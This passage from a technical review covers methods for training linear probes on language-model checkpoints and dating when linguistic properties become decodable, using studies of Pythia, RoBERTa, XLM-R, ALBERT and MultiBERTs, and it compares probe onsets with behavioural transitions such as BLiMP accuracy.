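| Bayazit and colleagues | BLOOM-1B | Same cosine; agreement accuracy in several languages | By 6 billion, with accuracy level after 55 billion |
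| Abrahao | OLMo 2 1B | Share of variance between categories of next token | High at 0.6 billion; low at 21 billion; higher again at 1.3 trillion; slightly lower at 4 trillion |
| Bayazit and colleagues | OLMo-1B | Cosine of middle-layer activations; BLiMP accuracy | About 2, 4 and 33 billion |
| Papadimitriou and Prince | Pythia-12B | Match between word-vector distances and linguistic data | Near final level for SimLex-999 by 21 billion; peak at about 45 billion |
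| Diehl Martinez and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B | CKA to the final checkpoint | 0.7 to 0.8 at 60 billion |
| Diehl Martinez and colleagues | Pythia-70M and 160M | CKA to the final checkpoint | About 0.5 at 60 billion |
| ITDA | Pythia-70M, 160M and 410M | Overlap of activation dictionaries with the final checkpoint | First two layers settle after 200 billion; the others do not settle |

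## Training probes at each checkpoint and dating what they find

A rising probe score can mean that the model has learned to encode a property. But a probe can also score well because it has memorized the answer for each word (which words are plural, for example), because the same words occur in its training and test sets, or because a model with random weights already carries the information. Even without these problems, two published rules for dating when the model began to encode the property can differ by a factor of 16 on the same curve.

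### Setting up the probe

For a property with two values, such as singular and plural, the usual linear probe is logistic regression. It computes the probability of "plural" from the vector *h* at a chosen token as 1/(1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *b*))). Training adjusts the weight vector *w* and the number *b* to minimize the average of −log *p* plus a penalty proportional to ‖*w*‖², where *p* is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. The researcher trains a new probe this way at every checkpoint on the same examples, so only the vectors *h* in the training data differ.

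The labels should be hard to guess from the words alone. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, probed Pythia for whether the subject was singular or plural in 320 prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet". They combined 20 nouns, each in the singular and the plural, with eight phrases that end in a singular noun. They recorded the vector at the last token, so the token itself gave no clue to the label. They used five-fold cross-validation and kept all prompts with the same subject noun in one fold, so the probe was always tested on nouns it had not trained on. A control probe that received only a list of the words in each prompt stayed near chance.

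Splitting the examples at random can make a probe look better than it is. In another experiment, He and colleagues probed for categories of words, and 37% of the positive test examples had a variant of the same word in the training set, such as "Dog" for "dog". Keeping all variants of a word in the same part of the split lowered the median final score from 0.874 to 0.841. One category had only 24 tokens, from 14 words, and its score fell to chance at every checkpoint, so its earlier success had come entirely from variants. For properties of running text, it also helps to keep all the tokens from one document in the same part. The split should stay the same at every checkpoint, because otherwise differences between splits add noise to the curve.

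Probe scores can change differently over training in different layers, so an onset found in one layer doesn't establish an onset for the whole model. Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models*, retrained XLM-R, a BERT-type model for 100 languages, and probed 39 checkpoints. Late in training, the final layer's scores fell for many languages while lower layers often kept improving. In the languages they examined layer by layer, the best layer beat the final one by 7.6 percentage points on average at labelling the grammatical link between two words. Someone who probed only the final layer might have concluded that the model was losing its knowledge of grammar. In ALBERT, Chiang and colleagues found that layers near the output started behind those near the input, overtook them and later declined.

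One solution is to let the probe learn a weighted sum of all the layers, as Liu and colleagues did for RoBERTa. Another is to pick the best layer at each checkpoint, but this requires validation data separate from the test set. With 320 test examples, the accuracy of a probe at chance has a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points, so the best of 24 independent layers would score about 55.5% on average even if none of them encoded the property. Real layers resemble each other, so the bias is smaller in practice, but it could still push a curve above a 55% threshold.

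The penalty on w matters because a probe with 768 inputs can fit almost any labelling of 700 examples perfectly, including a random one. The penalty's effect also depends on the length of the vectors, which can grow during training. If all vectors double in length, a w of half the size gives the same predictions with a quarter of the penalty. The probe can then fit its training examples more closely, and its score may change even though the information in the vectors has not. Scaling each column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 prevents this, if the researcher computes the column's original mean and standard deviation from the probe's training set. For the word categories, He and colleagues also chose the penalty's strength separately for each probe by testing three values within the training set.

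Plain accuracy is misleading when one label is rare. If 5% of words belong to a category, a probe that always predicts "no" is right 95% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on members and on non-members, is 50%. Cohen's kappa is useful for comparing properties with different numbers of classes. With *K* equally common classes, it is (accuracy − 1/*K*)/(1 − 1/*K*), which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect probe.

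### Controls

The untrained model is the most important control, because only a rise above the probe's score on it can be due to training. That score can be high. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) probed the MultiBERTs for nine properties, and at step 0 the F1 scores for parts of speech and coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing) were already above 60%. F1 combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The researchers suspect that the probes memorized the random but fixed vectors of individual words.

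Shuffling the labels among the examples shows what score the procedure gives when there is nothing to find. In the main task sets of He and colleagues, probes with shuffled labels stayed below 0.56. However, shuffling does not reveal whether a probe has memorized the labels of individual words, because it gives "casseroles" different labels in different sentences. To detect this memorization, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019. A control task assigns each word a random label and keeps it for every occurrence in both the training and test sets, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing each word's label. They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

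Selectivity can change during training even when accuracy hardly does. At step 0, every word has its own random vector, so a probe can easily memorize each word's label. Memorizing may become harder as the layers learn to mix in context. Suppose part-of-speech accuracy rises from 90% to 92% during training, while accuracy on the control task drops from 85% to 70%. Selectivity then rises from 5 to 22 points. The flat scores that Saphra and Lopez found in their recurrent model could have hidden a change of this kind. Selectivity should not replace the two accuracy scores, though, because it also rises if the model merely makes individual words harder to identify.

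There is good evidence that probes rely on memorized words. In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) removed a growing share of the weights from a RoBERTa model and probed the result for parts of speech. Accuracy on words frequent in the probe's training data stayed almost constant until 40% of the weights were gone. Accuracy on words rare in that data fell more. A simple precaution is to report accuracy separately for words the probe never trained on.

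Nikoulina and colleagues argue that a probe's memorizing does little harm when a study only compares models of the same size using the same probe, because any difference in scores must then come from the models. This is true, but the difference may be too small to be useful, since a probe that gets 90% of the answers from memory has little room to improve as the model learns grammar. They also cite a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which simple probes and a measure called description length showed the same trends. That study compared RoBERTa models trained on different amounts of text, so it is only indirect evidence about checkpoints.

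Description length measures how much effort it takes to extract a property, as well as how well the extraction works. Imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the vectors. Without a probe, each of 1,000 balanced binary labels costs one bit. With a probe, a label costs −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the probe gives to the correct answer, but the sender also has to transmit the probe. In the version that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used, which comes from Voita and Titov (2020), the total is:

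L = −E[Σ log₂ p(y|x)] + KL(β‖γ)

The sum runs over all examples, and E averages over β, the trained probe's distribution of weights. The second term is the number of bits needed to describe the probe, which grows with the distance between β and γ, a fixed starting distribution that favours small, sparse weights. If the labels take 100 bits at each of two checkpoints, but the probe takes 500 bits at the first and 200 at the second, the totals are 600 and 300. A much simpler probe can read the property at the second checkpoint, even though accuracy could be the same at both.

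In the MultiBERTs, the description length for parts of speech kept falling after F1 levelled off at around 10,000 steps. For coreference and inference (whether one sentence follows from another), F1 rose little while the description length fell. A plateau in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped changing how it encodes a property. The description length in bits depends on γ and the number of examples, so both have to stay the same across checkpoints.

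### Refit and frozen probes

A probe refit at each checkpoint shows whether a property is decodable there, while a probe frozen after its first fit shows whether the property is still in the direction where the probe found it. Suppose the vectors for singular and plural subjects lie, on average, two standard deviations on either side of the probe's boundary and scatter equally in all directions. A refit probe is right in Φ(2) = 97.7% of cases, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the direction that separates the two groups turns by an angle θ, the refit probe does as well as before, but the frozen probe's accuracy becomes Φ(2 cos θ), which is 97.0% at 20 degrees, 92.1% at 45, 84.1% at 60 and 50% at 90. Beyond 90 degrees it drops below chance, which indicates that the information is still there with its sign reversed.

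A frozen probe can also fail without any rotation. If all vectors shift by two standard deviations towards the plural side, half of the singular subjects cross the boundary, and accuracy falls to about 75%. Subtracting each checkpoint's mean vector before applying the probe corrects the shift and requires no labels.

If the frozen probe's score still falls after this correction while the refit probe's stays high, the model now encodes the information in a different direction. If both fall, the model has either lost the information or encodes it in a way that a linear probe can't read. A researcher can test whether the whole representation has rotated, or only the direction for this property, by computing the Procrustes rotation from the later activations to the earlier ones. This requires a separate set of unlabelled tokens, with many more tokens than the activations have dimensions. If the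 frozen probe works again on the rotated activations, the property's direction rotated with the rest of the representation.

*Subspace Chronicles* suggests that such movement is common. A probe for several classes has one weight vector per class, and together these span a subspace. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured the angles between the subspaces of refit probes at successive checkpoints. The cosines of these angles are calculated in the same way as canonical correlations, but from probe weights instead of activations. Between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, when the scores rose fastest, the subspaces turned by about 45 degrees from one checkpoint to the next. At the end of training, they still turned by 5 to 20 degrees between checkpoints, although F1 had mostly stopped changing. Those checkpoints are 100,000 steps apart, so the movement per step was very slow.

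These angles make it likely that a frozen probe would lose accuracy over a long stretch of training, but they don't measure how much. If two directions carry the same information, a newly trained probe may switch from one to the other while the old probe still works. Some of the angle may also come from variation in probe training rather than changes in the model. Training two probes on separate halves of the examples at the same checkpoint would show how much. The angles between runs with different seeds exceeded 80 degrees, so a probe from one run should not be expected to work on another.

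Researchers can also train a probe at the final checkpoint and apply it to earlier ones, to see when the property reaches its final direction. This curve has the same weakness as a convergence curve. If the direction followed a random walk from zero while the two groups stayed equally far apart, the final probe would already be right in 81% of cases after 20% of training, and the curve's rise would not show when the model learned the property.

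Blevins and colleagues probed checkpoints of XLM-R for whether two words are grammatically linked. When they trained and tested a probe on the same language, it reached 98% of its best accuracy by step 20,000 of the model's training. When they trained the probe on one language and tested it on another, reaching 98% of its best accuracy took 115,000 steps on average. A likely explanation is that the model first encoded these links in partly different directions for different languages and aligned them later, although differences in word order could also contribute.

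### Two rules for dating an onset

One common rule is to take the first checkpoint at which the score reaches a set share of its final value. Liu and colleagues used 90%, 95% and 97% of the highest score at any checkpoint, and Blevins and colleagues used 98%. He and colleagues instead date the start of what they call sustained decodability. This is the first checkpoint at which balanced accuracy is at least max(0.55, a₀ + 0.05) and stays at or above that level for the next two checkpoints, where a₀ is the balanced accuracy at step 0.

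The two invented probes in this table show how far apart the rules can be.

| Step | 0 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Probe B | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Probe A first reaches 0.81, which is 90% of its final score, at step 2,000. It passes 0.55, the threshold for sustained decodability, at step 128 and stays above it for the next two checkpoints. In Pythia, these onsets would be 4.2 billion and 0.27 billion tokens. Both are reasonable, but the first dates when the property was nearly as decodable as it would ever be, and the second dates when it first became decodable. Onsets from different studies can be meaningfully compared only if the studies used the same rule.

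Neither rule gives a useful date for probe B. It passes 90% of its final score, 0.846, at step 0, before training. Sustained decodability would require 0.95, which it never reaches. The problem occurs in practice. He et al. gave Pythia-6.9B prompts such as "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to" and used a probe to classify the recipient as the first or second name. Its accuracy was 0.928 at step 0. The first rule would date this to step 0 whatever happened later, because 90% of the final score can be at most 0.9. The second would require 0.978. If a probe starts above 0.95, the second rule's threshold is above 1 and no onset is possible. A harder version of the task or a measure such as description length may still show a change.

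Dating learning by when a score reaches a set share of its best value can give a date for something the model never learns. In one test that Liu and colleagues used, RoBERTa had to complete a sentence by choosing among words such as "never" and "always", and it scored best at initialization. Their threshold was 97% of the best performance, so by their rule RoBERTa had learned the task before training began. Using a share of the gain over step 0 avoids this problem, but the date is unstable when the gain is small.

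The sustained rule is sensitive to small test sets. He et al. included categories with as few as 20 tokens and tested on a third of them, or about seven. One more correct answer among seven raises balanced accuracy by 0.07, more than the required 0.05. The test words are also the same at every checkpoint, so a word that happens to be easy can raise accuracy at all three, and requiring three checkpoints gives less protection than three independent tests would. A researcher can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test words and recomputing the onset.

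It is best to report an early and a late date for each property, such as the sustained onset and the point where half of the gain has occurred, and to give each date as an interval between two checkpoints.

### Findings from BERT-type models

RoBERTa's linguistic probes made nearly all of their gains in the first 20% of updates, or about 25 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues found that knowledge of facts and common sense came more slowly. On most tests of these, the model took over half of training to reach 97% of its best score, and on some it never improved steadily. The order was generally the same when the researchers trained on other kinds and amounts of text. But the delay may partly reflect how the tests were scored. The linguistic scores come partly from trained classifiers, while the tests of facts and common sense use the model's own predictions. A fill-in test for facts counts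 an answer only if the model ranks the correct word above every other word in its vocabulary, which is a much stricter requirement than choosing among a few labels.

A window of 20% is also too coarse to locate the main rise. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that the earliest trained MultiBERTs, at step 20,000, already scored nearly as well as the final ones on many tasks. They therefore retrained all five runs from the published initial weights and saved 29 checkpoints up to that step. Most of the improvement came between steps 1,000 and 10,000, within the first 0.5% of the full run, with only minor differences between seeds. They put 10,000 steps at 133 million tokens, which implies about 52 tokens per training example. With full-length examples of 512 tokens, the total would be 1.3 billion tokens, so the step count is safer to cite.

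Chiang and colleagues found a similarly early rise in ALBERT for all four properties they probed, and similar results for BERT and ELECTRA, another BERT-type model. Their published curves come from layer 8 and average three neighbouring checkpoints. The averaging makes trends easier to see but blurs the timing of an abrupt change.

### Word categories and numbers

*Learning to Read Out* (He et al.) provides the most carefully controlled recent dates. It probes the unembedding matrix, which converts a GPT-type model's last vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The matrix has one row per token, and the paper tests whether a linear probe can recognize a word's category from its row. The 35 categories, such as nouns for animals, come from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. In Pythia-160M, the median balanced accuracy rose from 0.499 at step 0 to 0.874 at the end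 of training. Every category became decodable between steps 128 and 1,000 (0.27 to 2.1 billion tokens), 19 of them at step 256.

Step 512 is a safer date for the typical category. The onset rule compares each category only with its own score at step 0, so an early onset may reflect word frequency. Some categories can be predicted from a token's frequency, length, capitalization and similar features, without knowing its meaning. The median probe on the rows outperformed a probe on these features only from step 512 onwards. At that step, the probes for 33 of the 35 categories also beat the two other controls, which used random sets of similar tokens and labels shuffled among similar tokens. By step 1,000, all 35 did. In Pythia-1B, the median onset was step 512, but the researchers did not run these controls for that model.

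The rows are weights and do not vary with context, so these dates show when the model sorts its vocabulary, not when it can recognize an animal in a sentence. The subject-number probe is more relevant to information that depends on context. In Pythia-6.9B, it was close to its ceiling by step 512 (1.1 billion tokens), while the controls stayed near chance.

Some properties develop over a longer period. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how models represent the numbers 0 to 999. They trained models of about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text and probed each number's input embedding for its remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. Each number has a single embedding, so the probe is tested only on numbers it has not seen, and memorizing individual numbers cannot help. At the end of training, the probe's kappa on the best transformer was 0.96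 for division by 2 and 0.85 for division by 10.

They also measured the Fourier power of the embeddings, which is high at period 10 if the vectors follow a pattern that repeats every ten numbers. Power and probe scores both rose smoothly during training. This is a useful counterexample to the idea that decodable structure always appears suddenly, though it comes from one training setup, and an average over 1,000 numbers can rise smoothly even if the embeddings of individual numbers change abruptly.

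The same study shows why we can't use a change in geometry to date when a probe can first decode a property. The total Fourier power at a period *T* and its harmonics, divided by the number of embeddings, equals the variance between the average vectors of the *T* groups of numbers that have the same remainder when divided by *T*. A probe's accuracy also depends on how much the numbers vary within each group, and in which directions. A recurrent model trained on the same text had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its probe stayed at chance because the variation within the groups was too large for the probe to separate them. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to how common each number is, the Fourier peaks remained and the probe again fell to chance. Retraining on scrambled text takes a lot of compute, but it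 shows directly which regularities in the data a probe result depends on.

### Does syntax come before semantics?

The usual claim is that language models learn syntax first and meaning later. The evidence from probes is mixed.

| Study | Levels off early | Improves for longer | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues, ALBERT | Parts of speech and phrase types by 100,000 steps; coreference and semantic roles rise over the same period | None of the four; semantic roles peak near 150,000 steps | Shape of the curves |
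| Nikoulina and colleagues, RoBERTa | Parts of speech, phrase types and syntax trees by 30 to 60 epochs | Names and semantic roles | Shape of the curves |
| Blevins and colleagues, XLM-R | Whether two words are linked, by 20,000 steps | Inference, past 100,000 steps in most languages | 98% of the best score |
| Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, MultiBERTs | Parts of speech and topic by about 10,000 steps | Syntactic links and coreference to about 100,000 steps; names, sentiment and inference beyond | Share of final F1 and shape of the curves |

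XLM-R gives the claim its most consistent support. In 12 of the 13 languages with data for every task, parts of speech and the existence of links came first, then the type of link, then inference. However, the rule favours this order. Suppose a syntax probe rises from 85% to 92% during training and an inference probe from 35% to 60%. The final values are within the ranges Blevins and colleagues report, but the starting values are invented. The syntax probe reaches 98% of its best score after 74% of its gain, while the inference probe needs 95% of its gain. Inference would therefore seem to come later even if both curves had exactly the same shape. When the researchers tested probes across languages, only about 21% of language pairs followed the order.

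In the MultiBERTs, probe scores for topic levelled off as early as those for parts of speech, while scores for syntactic links took about ten times as long, so the models do not simply learn syntax before meaning. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they also scored each label separately. Nouns kept improving after determiners and pronouns had stopped, and names of people and organizations improved for longer than times and numbers. The slower labels cover large sets of words that keep growing as the model reads more text, rather than small sets that recur constantly. Among syntactic links, clauses and modifiers were also late, possibly because they depend on more distant words.

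Vocabulary size and the amount of context required therefore seem to explain the timing better than the difference between syntax and semantics. Parts of speech are usually easy in both respects, since common words make up most of a text and often have only one tag. Inference between sentences is difficult in both. This would also fit the early onsets in Pythia of WordNet categories, which are semantic but need no context.

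ALBERT's simultaneous rise is a weaker counterexample than it looks. Its four curves all climb within the first 100,000 steps, but they could still rise tens of thousands of steps apart, and in the MultiBERTs most of the rise happened in the first 10,000 steps. The models also differ in architecture and training text, so their step counts are not directly comparable.

A fairer test would give the same nouns two labels, one for singular or plural and one for living or non-living. Both probes would then have two classes and use the same sentences and vectors, and the researcher could hold out the same nouns from both. Recording the vectors at the noun and again at a later word would separate the effect of context from the effect of the property. Running this test on Pythia's early checkpoints with several seeds would show whether probes can decode number before meaning when the two tasks are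 otherwise equally hard.

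## Testing whether probe and behavioural transitions coincide

The subject-number probe on Pythia-6.9B was close to its ceiling by 1.1 billion tokens, while Pythia-1B's accuracy on BLiMP's agreement sentences kept rising until about 4.2 billion. The two results come from different models, sentences and kinds of score, and any of these differences could produce the gap. The gap therefore doesn't establish that models encode a subject's number some time before they use it to choose a verb. A fair comparison requires one training run, one set of items and comparable scores, along with a statement of how far apart the two onsets could be, given the spacing of the checkpoints.

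### Matching the items

The probe and the behavioural test for subject number can use the same prompts. Given "The keys to the cabinet", the probe predicts whether the subject is singular or plural from the vector at "cabinet", and the behavioural test compares the model's probabilities for "are" and "is" as the next word. The behavioural score should cover only the prompts held out from the probe's training. Otherwise, the two curves could differ because one set of nouns is easier.

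Even with matched items, the probe has an advantage. A GPT-type model's score for a token, called a logit, is the dot product of the last layer's rescaled vector *h* with the token's row *u* in the unembedding matrix. The model therefore scores "are" above "is" when (*u*_are − *u*_is)·*h* is positive. This is a linear classifier whose direction was set by the model's training. A probe refit on the same vector can use that direction or a better one, so with enough examples it should do at least as well as the model. We should therefore expect behaviour to lag somewhat behind the probe. The opposite order would be more surprising, and would often mean that the probe had too few examples or was fitted to a layer that the information had not yet reached.

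A constant preference for one answer also lowers behavioural accuracy but not probe accuracy. Ravulapalli and Chadha construct an extreme case in which the correct answer is 0 or 1, each half the time, and the model's final state encodes it perfectly. The logit for answer 0 is always 0, while the logit for answer 1 is −2 when the correct answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1. The model therefore always answers 0 and is right half the time, although the correct answer can be read from its logits every time.

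AUROC avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen example with one label scores higher than a randomly chosen example with the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In the constructed case, the difference between the two logits has an AUROC of 1 while accuracy is 50%. Reporting AUROC for both the probe and the output removes the effect of constant preferences. Accuracy is still worth reporting, because a model that always outputs "is" has not learned to produce agreement.

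### Limits on the lag

Suppose a probe's onset in Pythia first appears at the step 512 checkpoint and the behavioural onset at the step 2,000 checkpoint. The preceding checkpoints are at steps 256 and 1,000, so the probe's true onset lies between steps 256 and 512, and the behavioural one between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The lag is therefore between 1,000 − 512 = 488 and 2,000 − 256 = 1,744 steps, or 1.0 to 3.7 billion tokens. Subtracting 512 from 2,000 gives a single figure of 1,488 steps, which looks much more precise than the data allow.

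If the probe's onset lies between steps *a* and *b* and the behavioural onset between steps *c* and *d*, the lag lies between *c* − *b* and *d* − *a*. The order is certain only if *c* is at least *b*.

| Probe onset between steps | Behavioural onset between steps | Possible lag in steps | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 and 512 | 1,000 and 2,000 | 488 to 1,744 | The probe leads |
| 512 and 1,000 | 1,000 and 2,000 | 0 to 1,488 | The probe leads, perhaps by very little |
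| 1,000 and 2,000 | 1,000 and 2,000 | −1,000 to 1,000 | Either could lead |
| 0 and 20,000 (MultiBERTs) | 0 and 20,000 | −20,000 to 20,000 | Either could lead |

Two onsets at the same checkpoint are only weak evidence that the transitions coincide. If both onsets are first seen at Pythia's step 2,000 checkpoint, they could still be as much as 2.1 billion tokens apart. A claim that they coincide needs a stated tolerance, such as one doubling of the training text, and checkpoints close enough together to test it.

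### Accuracy and answer margins

A model's margin on an item is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. Accuracy is the share of items with a positive margin, so it can show a sharp transition even when the margins grow steadily. Suppose the margins at each checkpoint follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, and their mean climbs at a constant rate from −2 to 2. Accuracy then rises from 16% to 84% as the mean goes from −0.5 to 0.5, which is only a quarter of the climb.

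Accuracy on a test such as BLiMP starts near 50%, so it is more realistic to let the mean margin climb from 0 to 2. Accuracy then makes half of its gain by the time the mean margin reaches 0.34, or 17% of the way up, and 68% of its gain in the first quarter of the climb. If we compared a probe's accuracy with the model's average margin, the margin would therefore seem to lag even if the probe and the model had identical scores on every item.

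The simplest precaution is to use the same kind of score for the probe and the behaviour. Margins also need to be normalised, because the size of a probe's scores depends on the penalty on its weights. One way is to divide the difference between the average scores for singular and plural subjects by the within-group standard deviation. The result doesn't change if all the scores double, and it can keep rising after accuracy has reached 100%.

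Margins can also show improvement on items that the model still gets wrong. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave Pythia-1.4B a list of pairs and asked which item belonged to a given name. Among the model's errors, the correct answer ranked second of the 25 candidates in 12 of 232 cases at step 1,000 and in 43 of 193 at the end of training. The median gap between the logits of the model's answer and the correct one fell from 2.9 to 1.6. The two sets of errors contain different trials, so this comparison does not measure progress on fixed items, but accuracy would not reflect any progress on items the model still gets wrong.

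### Variation between checkpoints and seeds

A single checkpoint can give a misleading BLiMP score. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained models on artificial sequences such as nested brackets before training them on ordinary text. They compared these models with others that skipped the first stage, for 12 combinations of model size and training data. They estimated the first stage's effect on BLiMP both at step 10,000 and as an average over steps 5,000 to 10,000. The two estimates differed by 1.50 percentage points on average and had opposite signs in half of the combinations. For the average of ten other benchmarks, they differed by 0.54 points and the sign never changed.

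Longer runs had even larger swings. Among 3-billion-parameter models trained on web text, the one with the extra stage was 3.1 points ahead on BLiMP after 42 billion tokens and 15.5 points behind after 100 billion. It was still 1.6 points ahead on the other benchmarks at 100 billion tokens.

Adding test sentences would do little to reduce the fluctuations between checkpoints, because BLiMP already has 67,000 sentence pairs. If those pairs were independent, sampling error would be at most about 0.2 points. The fluctuations are mostly real changes in the models. For subject-verb agreement, the difference that Yamaguchi and colleagues measured had a standard deviation across checkpoints of 2.0 to 5.3 points, depending on the model and data.

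Fluctuations of this size bias estimates of when onsets occur. Suppose accuracy rises by one point per checkpoint, with independent fluctuations whose standard deviation is 2 points. After the underlying trend crosses the threshold, there is a 47% chance that at least one later score falls back below it. If the onset is defined as the point after which the score stays above the threshold, the estimate will then be too late. If the first crossing counts as the onset, the estimate is equally likely to be too early. When a behavioural score fluctuates more than a probe score, a behavioural change that coincides with the probe change can therefore appear to follow it under the first rule and precede it under the second. Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints reduces this bias but blurs abrupt changes, so both curves need the same averaging.

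A lag in one run might reflect only that run's initial weights or data order, which vary with the seed. *PolyPythias* adds enough seeds to give ten runs at each of the five smallest model sizes, which is enough to test the order of two onsets. A researcher would calculate the lag separately in each run. If neither onset tended to come first, the probability that all ten lags would have the same sign is only 0.2%, and the probability that at least nine would is 2.1%.

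Ten runs can also help distinguish a shared cause from a coincidence. Suppose the probe and behavioural onsets have the same standard deviation *s* across seeds, and let *r* be the correlation between them. The standard deviation of the lag is then *s*√(2(1 − *r*)).

- If probe and behaviour change in a single event, the lags should be close to zero and the onsets should move together across seeds. With *r* = 0.9, the lag varies by only 0.45*s*.
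- If behaviour depends on information that the model encodes earlier, the lags should be positive. Runs with a late probe onset should tend to have a late behavioural onset.
- If the two are unrelated, *r* is near zero and the lag varies by 1.41*s*, more than either onset does.

With ten runs, a correlation has to exceed 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, so only a strong relation would be detectable. Even a strong relation would be missed if all ten onsets fell between the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000, because they would all be recorded at the same step. The 160M runs that differ only in data order or only in initial weights could show which of the two shifts the onsets.

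### Syntax in BERT's attention

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) compared an internal sign of syntax with grammatical behaviour in the same runs. They trained three BERT models from different seeds and examined their attention heads, the parallel units in each layer's attention component. Each head assigns weights that determine how much information a word's position receives from every other position. In trained BERT models, some heads specialize in particular grammatical links, such as that between an adjective and its noun.

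The measure pairs each word with the other word that has the largest attention weight to or from it in a given head. For each type of grammatical link, it uses the head that most often identifies the correct partner. The score is the share of words that the chosen heads pair correctly. This is a stricter test than a linear probe because it trains no weights. It also detects only syntax that is visible in the attention pattern, so the model's vectors could have encoded the same links earlier in training.

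Chen and colleagues date a transition with the formula

break(*f*, Δ) = the *t* that maximizes [*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

which finds where a curve bends upwards most sharply. If a score is 10, 10, 30 and 50 at successive checkpoints, the break is at the second checkpoint, where the change per interval goes from 0 to 20. The formula dates the start of a rise, whereas a share-of-final-score rule dates a point near its end. It also returns a date for a curve that bends only slightly, so it can't show by itself that a transition occurred.

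In all three runs, the attention score jumped at about 20,000 steps (2.6 billion tokens), just as the loss began to fall steeply. The attention score then levelled off, but the loss kept falling until about step 30,000, and the break in BLiMP accuracy came during this later part of the fall. Grammatical behaviour therefore followed the attention structure by less than 10,000 steps, or 1.3 billion tokens. (The paper gives 100,000 steps as about 13 million tokens, but batches of 256 texts with 512 tokens each make it 13 billion.) The order was the same in each run, but the lag is at most two intervals if Δ is 5,000 steps, as in the paper's example.

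Chen and colleagues checked whether the abruptness came from scoring by accuracy. They instead used the average attention weight on the correct word and, for BLiMP, *p*/(*p* + *p̄*), where *p* and *p̄* are the probabilities of the grammatical and ungrammatical versions. Both curves still rose abruptly. The first check is convincing, but the second is only partly so, because the ratio is a logistic function of log *p* − log *p̄* and compresses large margins much as accuracy does. If that difference climbed steadily from −4 to 4, 48% of the ratio's rise would still come in the middle quarter of that climb. Plotting the difference itself would be a better check.

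They also plotted the results against measures of how far the weights had moved, instead of the number of training steps. The transitions remained, so a brief period of unusually large updates does not explain them. They concede that poor training settings could cause such transitions and that other settings might then remove them.

Chen and colleagues also took the activation vector for the marker that opens each text and estimated how many dimensions these vectors locally fill, using the distances between each vector and its two nearest neighbours. This estimate fell for most of training but rose between the jump in attention structure and the break in BLiMP accuracy. Performance on other language tasks, measured after fine-tuning, mostly improved when the attention structure appeared. Fine-tuning changes all the model's weights, so it is not a probe, but the result suggests that useful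 information became easier to extract before BLiMP accuracy rose sharply.

### Changing the attention structure during training

The order of two events does not show that the second depends on the first. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that penalizes or rewards attention between grammatically linked words. For each pair of linked words, the term uses the largest attention weight in any head, in both directions. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks, scored after fine-tuning.

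| Attention between linked words | Loss | BLiMP accuracy | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

With the penalty in place throughout training, neither the attention score nor BLiMP accuracy had a clear transition. The penalized models still passed 67% of the BLiMP pairs, keeping about 70% of the ordinary models' gain over chance. The seven-point difference between the penalized and ordinary models is only about two standard errors. A cautious conclusion is that the penalty removed the abrupt rise and part of the final ability. Chen and colleagues conclude that the attention structure is necessary for grammatical ability, which is too strong for these results.

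The penalty may also have affected more than syntax. Grammatically linked words are often close together, and in the penalized models the nearest words no longer received most of the attention. Attending less to nearby words could harm grammar and general prediction even if the model did not need heads specialized in grammatical links. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a closely related pattern could be responsible. A control that penalizes attention to equally distant but unlinked words would help separate the two explanations.

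Changing when the attention structure appears gives better evidence that it is connected to the break in BLiMP performance. When the researchers removed the penalty after a short time, the structure appeared earlier and more strongly than in ordinary training. When they kept the penalty longer, it appeared later and more weakly, and when they kept it long enough, it had no clear onset. The BLiMP break consistently followed the onset, even when the onset moved. We would not expect two unrelated changes to move together, although both could depend on something else that the penalty delays.

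More attention structure did not improve grammatical ability. Rewarding it throughout training left BLiMP accuracy at 0.74 and made the loss much worse. In these models, BLiMP accuracy began to rise before the attention score levelled off. This would be consistent with a threshold, where a model needs some syntactic attention but gains nothing from more. Such a threshold would make a close correlation between the two scores unlikely in fully trained models.

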